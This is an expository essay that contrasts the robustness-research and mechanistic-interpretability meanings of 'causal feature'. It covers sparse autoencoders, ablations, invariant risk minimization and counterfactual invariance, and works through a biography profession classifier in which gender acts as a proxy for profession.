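# Two Meanings of "Causal Feature" in Sparse Dictionary Interpretability

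## Sparse dictionaries, interventions and the biography example

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by analysing its internal activity. One of the field's main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called a sparse dictionary. Researchers search these dictionaries for directions that represent something a person can name, and they often call the ones that matter to the model's behaviour "causal features". The phrase has an older, different meaning in research on why classifiers fail outside their training data. Distinguishing the two meanings requires some technical background and an example, a classifier that sorts short biographies by profession.

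### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that later layers take as input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a layer of 512 neurons in a small model, so each activation there is a list of 512 numbers, one per neuron. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that experimenters can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

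Interpreting neurons one by one mostly fails because many are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated concepts. An observer who knows that such a neuron fired can infer little about the input. One neuron in that small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an older vision model, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

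Directions match concepts better than neurons do. An activation with 512 entries is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a concept can correspond to any direction in that space, whether or not it lines up with a neuron. The standard example comes from word embeddings, which represent single words as vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", so the difference between "man" and "woman" serves as a gender direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states the general hypothesis that a network's activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the sum at the token "Canada" might include directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and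 "noun". On this view, polysemantic neurons are to be expected because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the architecture fixes the axes while training determines the directions, and several directions can have components along the same axis.

A network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. A network that uses these extra directions is in superposition. This causes interference, because an active concept also produces faint activity along the directions of other concepts that are not exactly at right angles to its own. Interference stays low as long as concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are present in any one input. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five concepts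 in two dimensions. When the concepts were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

These are toy results, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far they carry over to real networks. Superposition also probably doesn't fully explain unreadable neurons. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, it is ambiguous, but the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, without any superposition.

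### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. An SAE does this in two steps. Write x for an activation. The encoder turns x into a much longer list f, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from f:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and σ is a function that sets most entries of f to zero. (Some versions subtract c from x before encoding.) Each entry of f belongs to one latent, the unit of the dictionary. A latent has an encoder row, which determines its activation fᵢ, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to fᵢ. Many papers call the latent a "feature". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use that word only for the human-interpretable concept that a latent may or may not capture, which avoids a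 lot of confusion.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises lists f that are not sparse, and λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. Many versions add an auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped firing. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 latents for 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

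SAE designs differ mainly in how they get sparsity. Suppose the encoder computes the values 4.0, 2.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −1.0 for five latents, before σ. The original design uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so four latents stay active. To discourage small activations, it sets S(f) to the L1 norm, which is the sum of the activations. This penalty works, but it also reduces the activations of latents that ought to be active. If a latent's direction has length one and its concept is present with strength a, its share of the loss is (a − f)² + λf. This is smallest at f = a − λ/2, so the SAE systematically underestimates the strength, an effect called shrinkage. L1 training also needs a constraint on the length of the decoder directions, because otherwise the SAE could halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

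The TopK design of Gao and colleagues drops the penalty, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. It keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the latents at 4.0 and 2.5 keep their full values. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant that keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.

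JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each latent its own threshold θ. Values below θ become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. With θ = 0.5 for all five latents, the result matches the TopK case, but the number of active latents can now vary between inputs. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, so it does not penalise how strongly they activate. The thresholds are awkward to train because a tiny shift in one usually does not change the loss, which leaves the optimiser without a gradient to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient of the average loss from the values that fall close to the threshold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the state of the art.

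No dictionary reconstructs activations perfectly. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest SAE's reconstruction, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Concepts also don't reliably get their own latents. A latent may mix in part of a correlated concept (hedging) or fail to fire where a more specific latent has taken over (absorption). *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) compares these two faults.

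Latents are still easier to interpret than neurons. To interpret one, a researcher looks at the passages on which it fires most strongly and the words whose probability changes most when it is removed. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people to do this for units of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and to score each unit's interpretability from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen latents 52.8. Among the units with the largest estimated effects on a biography classifier, neurons averaged 36.0 and latents 81.5. The raters came from a chat channel for machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so the scores reflect how well specialists can interpret the units.

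### Probes and ablations

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on a model's activations while leaving the model frozen. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of x, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability, such as the probability that a text is about a nurse. If the probe is accurate on new texts, the activations contain information about the concept in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. A probe can also take latents as its input. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, fitted a separate probe to every latent for each task, and recorded the best, to test whether the dictionary has a single latent that tracks the concept. In the biography experiments, Marks and colleagues averaged Pythia-70M's activations over all the tokens of a biography and trained a linear probe on the average. They then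 studied the frozen model and the probe together as one classifier.

An ablation is an experiment on the model's computation. The researcher runs the model on an input, sets the activation of one latent to zero, and lets the rest of the model run on the altered activation. This subtracts fᵢdᵢ from x. Marks and colleagues add back the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that the output changes only because of the ablated latent and not the dictionary's errors. If the probability of "nurse" drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the latent was contributing to that prediction on that input. Some experiments set the latent to its average over a dataset instead of to zero, which removes what is specific to the input and keeps what the inputs have in common. Marks and colleagues use averages in their study of English grammar and zeros for the biographies.

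### Bias in Bios

The biographies come from a dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built for *Bias in Bios*, a study of gender bias in automated recruiting. They searched sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. After removing duplicates, they had 397,340 English biographies covering 28 occupations, ranging from 1,406 biographies for rappers to 118,400 for professors. The median biography is 72 tokens long.

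Each biography is labeled with a profession and a gender. The profession comes from the opening sentence, which the classifier does not see. The gender comes from the pronouns, since such biographies are usually written in the third person. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a binary gender label leaves some people out. They illustrate the task with an invented nurse called Nancy Lee. Without the first sentence, her biography includes her graduation from Lehigh University and her experience in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. "Patient support" is evidence of her profession, while "she" and "Nancy" are evidence of her gender and, where most nurses are women, indirect evidence of her profession too.

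The second kind of clue remains after the pronouns and names are deleted. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs", then trained two classifiers to guess gender from the remaining text, using equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations. The classifiers were right 65.5 and 68.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing, so traces of gender are spread over the rest of the vocabulary.

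Marks and colleagues kept only the biographies of professors and nurses and made two datasets from them. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They trained the classifier on the ambiguous set and tested it on the balanced one.

In the ambiguous set, every woman is a nurse and every man is a professor. A classifier that answers "nurse" for every woman makes no mistakes there, and neither does one that relies on words about nursing, so the training labels give no reason to prefer either. The designer wants the classifier to use profession. Gender is a proxy, useful only because it happens to accompany profession in these data. On the balanced set, the rule based on profession would still be right every time, while the rule based on gender would be right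 for half the biographies and wrong for every male nurse and every female professor. Marks and colleagues chose this arrangement as a worst case. It is more extreme than most real data, but it lets anyone tell afterwards which signal the classifier picked up.

One latent in Pythia-70M fires on female-related words in biographies of women and makes words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. A simpler, hypothetical latent might fire on "she". If a researcher ablates it and the classifier changes its label for some biographies from "nurse" to "professor", the latent is a causal feature in the sense that the classifier's output depends on it. In another sense it is not, because a pronoun does not make anyone a nurse, and the link between the two breaks once the data include male nurses and female professors.

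## "Causal feature" in research on robustness

Robustness researchers study why a classifier that does well on data like its training data fails on other data. Many of them blame features that predict the label without causing it, and they use "causal" for features that do cause it. In this usage, both the cause and the effect are outside the model. Whether a feature is causal depends on how some variable in the world relates to the label, so one could in principle determine this without looking inside the model.

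### Causes and mechanisms

The usual test for a cause is an intervention. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. Similarly, the frequency of storks in Europe predicts human birth rates reasonably well, yet bringing in more storks would not produce more babies. The correlation alone cannot show this, since it could arise whether storks bring babies, babies attract storks, or something else, such as economic development, affects both.

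A structural causal model supplies the missing information. It has one equation for each variable:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ, the variables that directly cause it, and Uᵢ stands for random influences that the model does not explain. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each parent to Xᵢ. An intervention replaces one equation, for example by fixing Xᵢ at some value, and leaves the others unchanged.

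This picture assumes that one mechanism can change without disturbing the rest, which Schölkopf and colleagues call the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Their example is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have stations at different altitudes, so their data differ. But the distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both, because it depends on physics. The distribution of altitude at a given temperature can differ between the countries, because it also depends on where each one put its stations.

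In that example, someone has already picked out altitude and temperature as the variables. A text or photograph arrives as tokens or pixels, and the variables that matter are not directly observed. Causal representation learning is the task of discovering high-level causal variables from such low-level data. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) says the field aims to recover both the hidden variables, in interpretable form, and the causal graph that connects them.

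### Causal and anticausal prediction

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call prediction causal when the input X causes the output Y, and anticausal when Y causes X. In their account, recognising handwritten digits is anticausal because the label causes the input. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention guides the pen that produces the image.

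The direction matters when the data change. In causal prediction, P(Y|X) describes the mechanism itself, and a change in the inputs gives no reason to expect the mechanism to change. (A simple function fitted to limited data may still do badly on inputs that were rare in training.) In anticausal prediction the mechanism is P(X|Y), but the classifier needs the reverse:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X)

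This quantity depends on P(Y), the frequency of each label. Suppose the phrase "patient support" appears in 40 per cent of nurses' biographies and 2 per cent of professors'. If the two professions are equally common, a biography with the phrase has a 95 per cent chance of belonging to a nurse. If only one biography in ten is a nurse's, the chance falls to 69 per cent, even though the phrase is as frequent within each profession as before.

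### Invariance across environments

Stable relationships can also be a clue to unidentified causes. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a training method on this idea in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They begin with an imagined classifier that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of its cow photographs show green pastures and most of its camel photographs show deserts, so it relies on the background and fails on cows at the beach. They call a correlation spurious if one does not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. This defines spuriousness by stability, although they later connect it to causation.

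Detecting instability requires data on the same variables from several environments, meaning different places, times or conditions. If 80 per cent of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90 per cent in another's, the link between cows and grass varies by country. Pooling and shuffling the photographs, as is common in machine learning, discards this evidence.

A small example shows how the comparison singles out a cause. Let N(0, v) be random noise with mean zero and variance v:

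X₁ ← N(0, σ²)

Y ← X₁ + N(0, σ²)

X₂ ← Y + N(0, 1)

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The task is to predict Y in two environments, where σ² is 10 in the first and 20 in the second. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in both environments. For X₂ alone, it is 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second. When both variables are used, the coefficient on X₁ falls from 0.09 in the first environment to 0.05 in the second, and the coefficient on X₂ rises from 0.91 to 0.95. Ordinary training on the pooled data therefore relies mostly on X₂, which is an effect of Y. This works until something other than Y disturbs X₂. If someone sets X₂ to a million, the trained model's predictions become absurd, but predictions from X₁ alone are as good as before.

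Invariant risk minimization extends this comparison to features that the model has to learn. Let Φ be a function that extracts features from the input, w a classifier that uses them, and Rᵉ the average loss in environment e. The method solves

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w being the best classifier for Φ in every environment e.

Grass fails the constraint because its best weight differs between countries. The constraint is hard to optimise directly, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty. The penalty is large when a slight rescaling of the model's output would noticeably change the loss in some environment.

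Arjovsky and colleagues tested this version on handwritten digits that they had coloured red or green. The label was 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but they flipped it at random a quarter of the time. Colour agreed with the label in 80 per cent of images in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4 per cent accuracy in training but 17.1 per cent in the test, far below random guessing, because the model had learned to rely on colour. Their method reached 70.8 per cent in training and 66.9 per cent in the test. A model that saw only grey images scored 73.0 per cent in the test. They call the digit shapes "the causal features", a clear example of the older usage.

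Whether an invariant predictor is also causal depends on the environments across which it must be invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any intervention that preserves the average value of Y given its direct causes and keeps the noise in Y within a finite range. Such interventions can break Y's relation to its effects, or to variables that share a cause with it, but not its relation to its direct causes. A predictor is therefore invariant across all the allowed environments if and only if it predicts Y from its direct causes alone.

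### When invariance misleads

No researcher has data from all admissible environments. Two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, so every correlation looks stable across them. The ambiguous set of biographies is an extreme case, because gender predicts profession perfectly in any subset. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which applies measures from causal representation learning to sparse autoencoders, notes that no model can be expected to separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions. Dividing the data by an arbitrary variable produces different environments, but it can also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance the researcher is looking for.

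The mathematical guarantee also covers only linear models, because Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a comparable result for nonlinear ones. They proved that invariance across the training environments extends to all others if the number of training environments grows with the number of parameters in the representation, though they found that two were often enough in practice. A model that is too simple can also miss a real cause. If Y = X² and X is symmetric around zero, the only invariant linear rule ignores X, although X is the only cause of Y.

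A correlation can also be stable without being causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the peak brightness of the night, so the two rise and fall together. Changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but someone might still predict tides fairly well from the brightness of the night. The lack of a causal link would show up only in an environment that interferes with one of the two, such as a dammed estuary, and ordinary data may include no such environment.

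### Counterfactual invariance

A different approach starts from the variable that the designer wants the classifier to ignore. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, informally define a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on some aspect of the input that an analyst thinks should not matter. Let Z be that aspect, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had been z and all else had stayed fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

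f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

For the biographies, Z is gender. The classifier should give the biography of Nancy Lee, the invented nurse, the same label it would give the biography she would have had as a man. That text would contain "he" and another first name, and perhaps subtler differences. The definition depends on both the model (whether its output changes) and the world (how the text would have differed).

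Because nobody can observe the second biography, Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that any counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy in observed data. In the anticausal case, f(X) must be independent of Z given Y, so the classifier's scores must have the same distribution for women and men among nurses, and likewise among professors. In the causal case, if a common cause links Y and Z and the sampling does not depend on them, f(X) must be independent of Z without conditioning on Y. A predictor can meet these conditions without being counterfactually invariant, because the conditions concern whole distributions while the definition concerns individual texts. The anticausal condition cannot be checked in the ambiguous set, which has no male nurses or female professors.

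Enforcing the wrong condition gives worse results. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues assigned each Amazon clothing review a random yes-or-no value and altered common words to match, for example by turning "the" into "thexxxxx". They then trained models to predict the review's score, an anticausal task, and counted how often the prediction changed when they reversed the alteration. A penalty for violating the anticausal condition reduced such changes to 1.4 per cent of reviews, while the best result with the other penalty was 2.8 per cent. In a second anticausal task, with unaltered reviews, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives.

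Arjovsky and colleagues let a classifier use only direct causes of the label. Veitch and colleagues also allow effects of the label, provided that Z does not influence them. "Patient support" fails the first standard because it is an effect of being a nurse, but it passes the second if gender makes no difference to whether a nurse's biography includes it. The second standard can still be too strict, because it excludes anything that both profession and gender influence, even if it would help in every environment.

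### The causal graph of a biography

One can draw a causal graph for the biographies with profession, gender and text as its variables. An arrow runs from profession to text, because nurses' biographies describe nursing. Another runs from gender to text, because gender affects pronouns, names and the less obvious vocabulary that let De-Arteaga and colleagues guess gender without names or pronouns. A third plausibly runs from gender to profession, since upbringing, social expectations and hiring can all affect which professions women and men enter. The anticausal graph of Veitch and colleagues has the first two arrows but not the third. The classifier predicts profession from text, which is the reverse of the first arrow's direction.

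Selecting biographies for the ambiguous set adds a link between gender and profession that is unrelated to how people choose their work. This makes the correlation perfect, no matter how weak the third arrow is.

In the graph, the words in a biography are effects, so the graph does not support the idea that a good classifier relies on the "real cause" of the label. Adding "patient support" to a professor's biography does not make the professor a nurse, and neither does changing "he" to "she". Even a sentence about a nursing degree is an effect, although the degree itself may have helped its holder become a nurse. "Patient support" is evidence of the profession itself, while "she" is evidence of gender, which may be one of the causes of profession. If either signal reveals a cause of the label, it is therefore the proxy, "she".

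The criterion of Arjovsky and colleagues, taken literally, leads to the same odd result. If gender is a direct cause of profession, their ideal predictor would use gender and any other direct causes it could recover from the text, and would ignore words about a nurse's daily work. The link between gender and profession may vary between countries and decades, but their definition of admissible environments excludes any variation that is a change in how profession depends on its direct causes. A designer has good reasons to want the classifier to ignore gender, but they do not include gender being causally irrelevant.

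Whether a feature causes the label also depends on how the label was produced. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which two students debate this. One cites the view that recognising digits is anticausal, meaning that the label causes the image. The other replies that most labels come from people looking at the image, so the image causes the label. Both can be right about different datasets. In the coloured digits, the experimenters computed the label from the digit, so the digit's shape was a cause of the label. In the biographies, the label comes from the opening sentence, so the words given to the classifier played no part in producing it. If annotators had read those words and guessed the profession, "patient support" would have been a cause of the label, though still not of anyone's profession.

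### Non-causal, unstable and unintended

"Spurious" can therefore mean that a correlation is non-causal, that it is unstable, or that the designer does not want the model to use it. These meanings often coincide, which partly explains why people confuse them. In a study of chest X-rays that Bell and Wang discuss, a model meant to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a position that varied between hospitals. The token does not cause pneumonia, its position is informative only for particular hospitals, and no designer would want the model to use it.

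| Signal and what it predicts | Does it cause the label? | Is the link stable? | Does the designer want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude, for temperature | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Brightness of the night, for tidal range | No, the moon affects both | Yes | Depends on the purpose |
| "Patient support", for nurse | No, it is an effect | Mostly | Yes |
| "She", for nurse | No, but it reveals a possible cause | No | No |
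| Position of the metal token, for pneumonia | No | No | No |

Few researchers use the causal meaning. Bell and Wang (2026) examined 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, and only 12 (4 per cent) described spuriousness in causal terms. The most common concern was whether a correlation holds on new data (126 papers), followed by whether it is relevant to the task (104), whether it is harmful (80) and whether a human would use it (53). A paper could count in more than one group.

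These concerns can conflict. A human reader might well take "she" as a hint that someone is a nurse, so a standard of human-likeness would not rule out that correlation. In a country where nearly all nurses are women, the correlation would also hold on new data. It would still be harmful in a recruiting tool that overlooked male nurses. Bell and Wang add that researchers rarely specify which new data a correlation has to hold on, and that no correlation holds on all possible data. They conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer or user intends and is rarely a property of the data. This slightly overstates the case, since whether a correlation holds on a given new dataset is a matter of fact, but the choice of dataset does depend on someone's purpose.

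Definitions sometimes shift from one meaning to another. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) first gives the statistical meaning, a correlation that is coincidental or due to an outside variable. Its formal definition then requires an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label. This is a different condition, because brightness at night predicts the tide even though the correlation is due to an outside variable. Bell and Wang also quote Joshi and colleagues (2022), who call a correlation undesirable if the feature is irrelevant to the label and neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting it. Like "she", "patient support" is neither necessary nor sufficient, since some nurses' biographies lack the phrase and some doctors' biographies contain it, so only the judgement of relevance can distinguish the two features.

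Gender is the proxy in the biographies, but it is the variable of interest in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025), which studied tests that measure how models treat images of women and men differently. In these tests, the objects and backgrounds that accompany gender are spurious. A classifier given only a list of the objects in each image could predict the person's gender with 71 to 81 per cent accuracy, depending on the benchmark. Hiding a tenth of the objects changed the measured bias of the model LLaVA-OneVision by 20.1 per cent on average.

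Each meaning requires different evidence. Showing that gender is a non-causal signal for profession would require an intervention or a defensible causal graph, and the graph above suggests the opposite. Showing that gender is an unstable signal requires data in which its correlation with profession differs, such as the balanced set. The claim that gender is unintended rests on the designer's purpose, so no measurement of the biographies could establish or refute it.

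## "Causal feature" in mechanistic interpretability

In mechanistic interpretability, a causal feature is something inside the network, such as the activation of a latent, that changes the network's output. The definition refers to nothing outside the network except its input, so a researcher can show that a classifier uses a feature without knowing whether the classifier's answers are correct.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) traces part of the confusion to the word "feature". In causal representation learning, a feature is a hidden variable that helped generate the data. Interpretability researchers use the word for any meaningful information they can extract from activations, without assuming any such variable. Depending on the paper, a feature may be a neuron, a direction, a latent or a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that produces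 some behaviour). Researchers can intervene on all of these.

The method came from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. An early use of it on language models also concerned gender. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), Vig and colleagues traced gender bias through the layers of a transformer in 2020, and several later techniques rely on the same kind of intervention.

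### The indirect effect

The basic measurement is the indirect effect:

IE = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

Here x is the input and a is the activation of the component under study. The metric m is a number the researcher calculates from the model's output, such as the probability of "nurse". do(a = a′) means that the researcher runs the model on x, sets a to a′, and recomputes everything downstream. The indirect effect is the resulting change in m.

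The value a′ often comes from a second input. In an example from Marks and colleagues, x is "The teacher", the second input is "The teachers", and m is log P("are") − log P("is"). Changing the word in the prompt would alter many components at once. Keeping the prompt fixed and giving one component the value it has for "The teachers" isolates the part of the change in m that passes through that component, which is why the effect is called indirect. A large positive effect means that changing this component strongly shifts the model from "is" toward "are".

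For the profession classifier, Marks and colleagues set a′ to zero because a biography has no obvious input to pair it with. The indirect effect is then the effect of an ordinary ablation. Their metric is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. If ablating a latent lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the indirect effect is ln 0.9 − ln 0.6, or about 0.41. A positive value means the latent was raising the probability of the correct label, and a negative value means it was lowering it. They sum a latent's effects over all tokens in a biography and then average over biographies.

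### Estimating many effects at once

An exact measurement needs a new run of the model for every latent at every token, and the dictionaries for even a small model like Pythia-70M have hundreds of thousands of latents. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient:

IE ≈ ∇ₐm · (a′ − a)

The gradient ∇ₐm is the rate at which m changes as a moves away from its original value. Multiplying it by the difference a′ − a gives the effect the intervention would have if m kept changing at that rate. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component in the model.

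Attribution patching's estimate can be badly wrong when the output has saturated. Suppose a latent adds 4 to a probe's score, nothing else contributes, and the probability of "nurse" is 1/(1 + e^−score). The probability is then 0.98, and ablating the latent lowers it to 0.50, so the true effect is −0.48. But the curve is almost flat at a score of 4, with a slope of 0.018, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 0.018 × (−4), or −0.07.

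Integrated gradients correct for this by averaging the slope over N points on the straight line between a′ and a:

IE ≈ (1/N) Σ_α ∇ₐm[at αa + (1 − α)a′] · (a′ − a), for α = 0, 1/N, …, (N − 1)/N

With N = 10, the number Marks and colleagues use, the estimate in the example is −0.53. They found that the simpler method was accurate for most latents but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients did much better. Integrated gradients requires more computation because each of the N points needs its own gradient, and components that feed into one another need separate passes.

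As N grows, the estimate converges on the exact effect of the intervention. This is a mathematical identity, so *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) concludes that a close match between integrated gradients and measured ablations shows only that the numerical approximation is good. The match is not additional evidence about how the model works.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

A large indirect effect shows that a component matters, but not what it contributes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test a hypothesis about what it contributes. The hypothesis consists of a simple algorithm with a few named variables and an alignment that matches each variable to part of the network. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input, the base, while fixing the part matched to a variable at the value it has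 for another input, the source. The researcher then makes the corresponding change in the algorithm and checks whether its output agrees with the network's.

One of their examples is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Suppose a researcher believes that certain neurons hold the result for the second pair, and takes a base input in which both pairs match, so that the answer is "true". If the researcher replaces those neurons' values with their values from a source input whose second pair does not match, the answer should become "false". If the source's second pair consists of different shapes that do match, the answer should stay "true". Setting the neurons to zero could show that the network needs them, but the interchanges also test whether the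 output changes or stays the same as the algorithm predicts.

When the network and the algorithm agree under every such intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simplified description that stays correct when someone interferes with the parts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers aim for approximate abstraction with large language models. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interventions after which the outputs agree. The method also works for variables spread over many neurons, so researchers can apply it to directions.

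A high interchange accuracy is stronger evidence than a single ablation, but both are evidence only about how the model computes its output. An algorithm that uses only a person's gender and predicts "nurse" for every woman might match the biography classifier very well. A high interchange accuracy would then show in some detail that the classifier predicts profession from gender, but not whether it should.

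### A classifier with two terms

An invented classifier shows how a feature can be causal in one sense but not the other. Let P be profession (+1 for a nurse, −1 for a professor) and G be gender (+1 for a woman, −1 for a man). The classifier computes 0.5P + 2G and answers "nurse" if the result is positive and "professor" if it is negative. Ablating a term means setting it to zero.

| Biography | Score | Score without P | Score without G |
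|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 2.5 (right) | 2 (right) | 0.5 (right) |
| Male professor | −2.5 (right) | −2 (right) | −0.5 (right) |
| Male nurse | −1.5 (wrong) | −2 (wrong) | 0.5 (right) |
| Female professor | 1.5 (wrong) | 2 (wrong) | −0.5 (right) |

The classifier is 100 per cent accurate on the ambiguous set, which covers only the first two rows, and ablating either term alone does not change that. But ablating P changes the score by 0.5 and ablating G changes it by 2, so both terms are causal features in the interpretability sense, and gender has four times the effect of profession. Someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the classifier uses neither term, although ablating both would leave a score of zero and no answer.

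On the balanced set, the classifier predicts profession correctly only half the time. Ablating P changes nothing, while ablating G raises accuracy to 100 per cent. The classifier's formula is the same as on the ambiguous set, so it uses gender just as much, but the relation between gender and profession in the data has changed. The jump in accuracy therefore depends on both the model's weight of 2 on gender and the make-up of the dataset. The size of an effect inside the model cannot by itself identify the intended signal, and in this example the proxy has the larger effect.

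### What an effect depends on

An indirect effect depends on the replacement value, the metric and the set of inputs. In the two-term classifier, setting G to zero changes no answers on the ambiguous set. Giving each biography the opposite value of G, as an interchange with a biography of the other gender would, lowers a female nurse's score from 2.5 to −1.5 and accuracy on the ambiguous set from 100 per cent to 0. Reversing P instead lowers her score only to 1.5, so accuracy stays at 100 per cent. The interchange shows which signal decides the answer even though the data contain no male nurses, but it requires a component that carries gender separately from profession.

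Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a similar sensitivity in a real model, GPT-2 XL, when they studied how it recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the prompt, restored the original activations a few layers at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. When they corrupted the prompt with random noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16. When they replaced the Eiffel Tower with another landmark, the peak was only a fifth to a half as high and no longer stood out. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it does not normally enter. Zeroing a component can do the same, as Huang (2026) notes in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* about attention heads, which move information between tokens. The problem is probably milder for latents, since they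 are zero on most inputs, but zeroing a latent may still create an unusual state when the rest of the activation normally occurs with that latent active.

The choice of metric also matters on the ambiguous set, because accuracy hides effects that the score shows. Huang had the same problem with GPT-2 small on a task that required copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The model was right 99.5 per cent of the time, so ablating a head could make it noticeably less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right word. Ablating any one of the five heads chosen for their large effects lowered it by 0.41 on average in new examples, which corresponds to cutting the probability by about a third. The average for randomly chosen heads was 0.03. It remained unclear whether the five heads matter for copying in particular, because ablating them also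 hurt the model on arithmetic, and the difference in effect between the two tasks was not reliably larger than for random heads.

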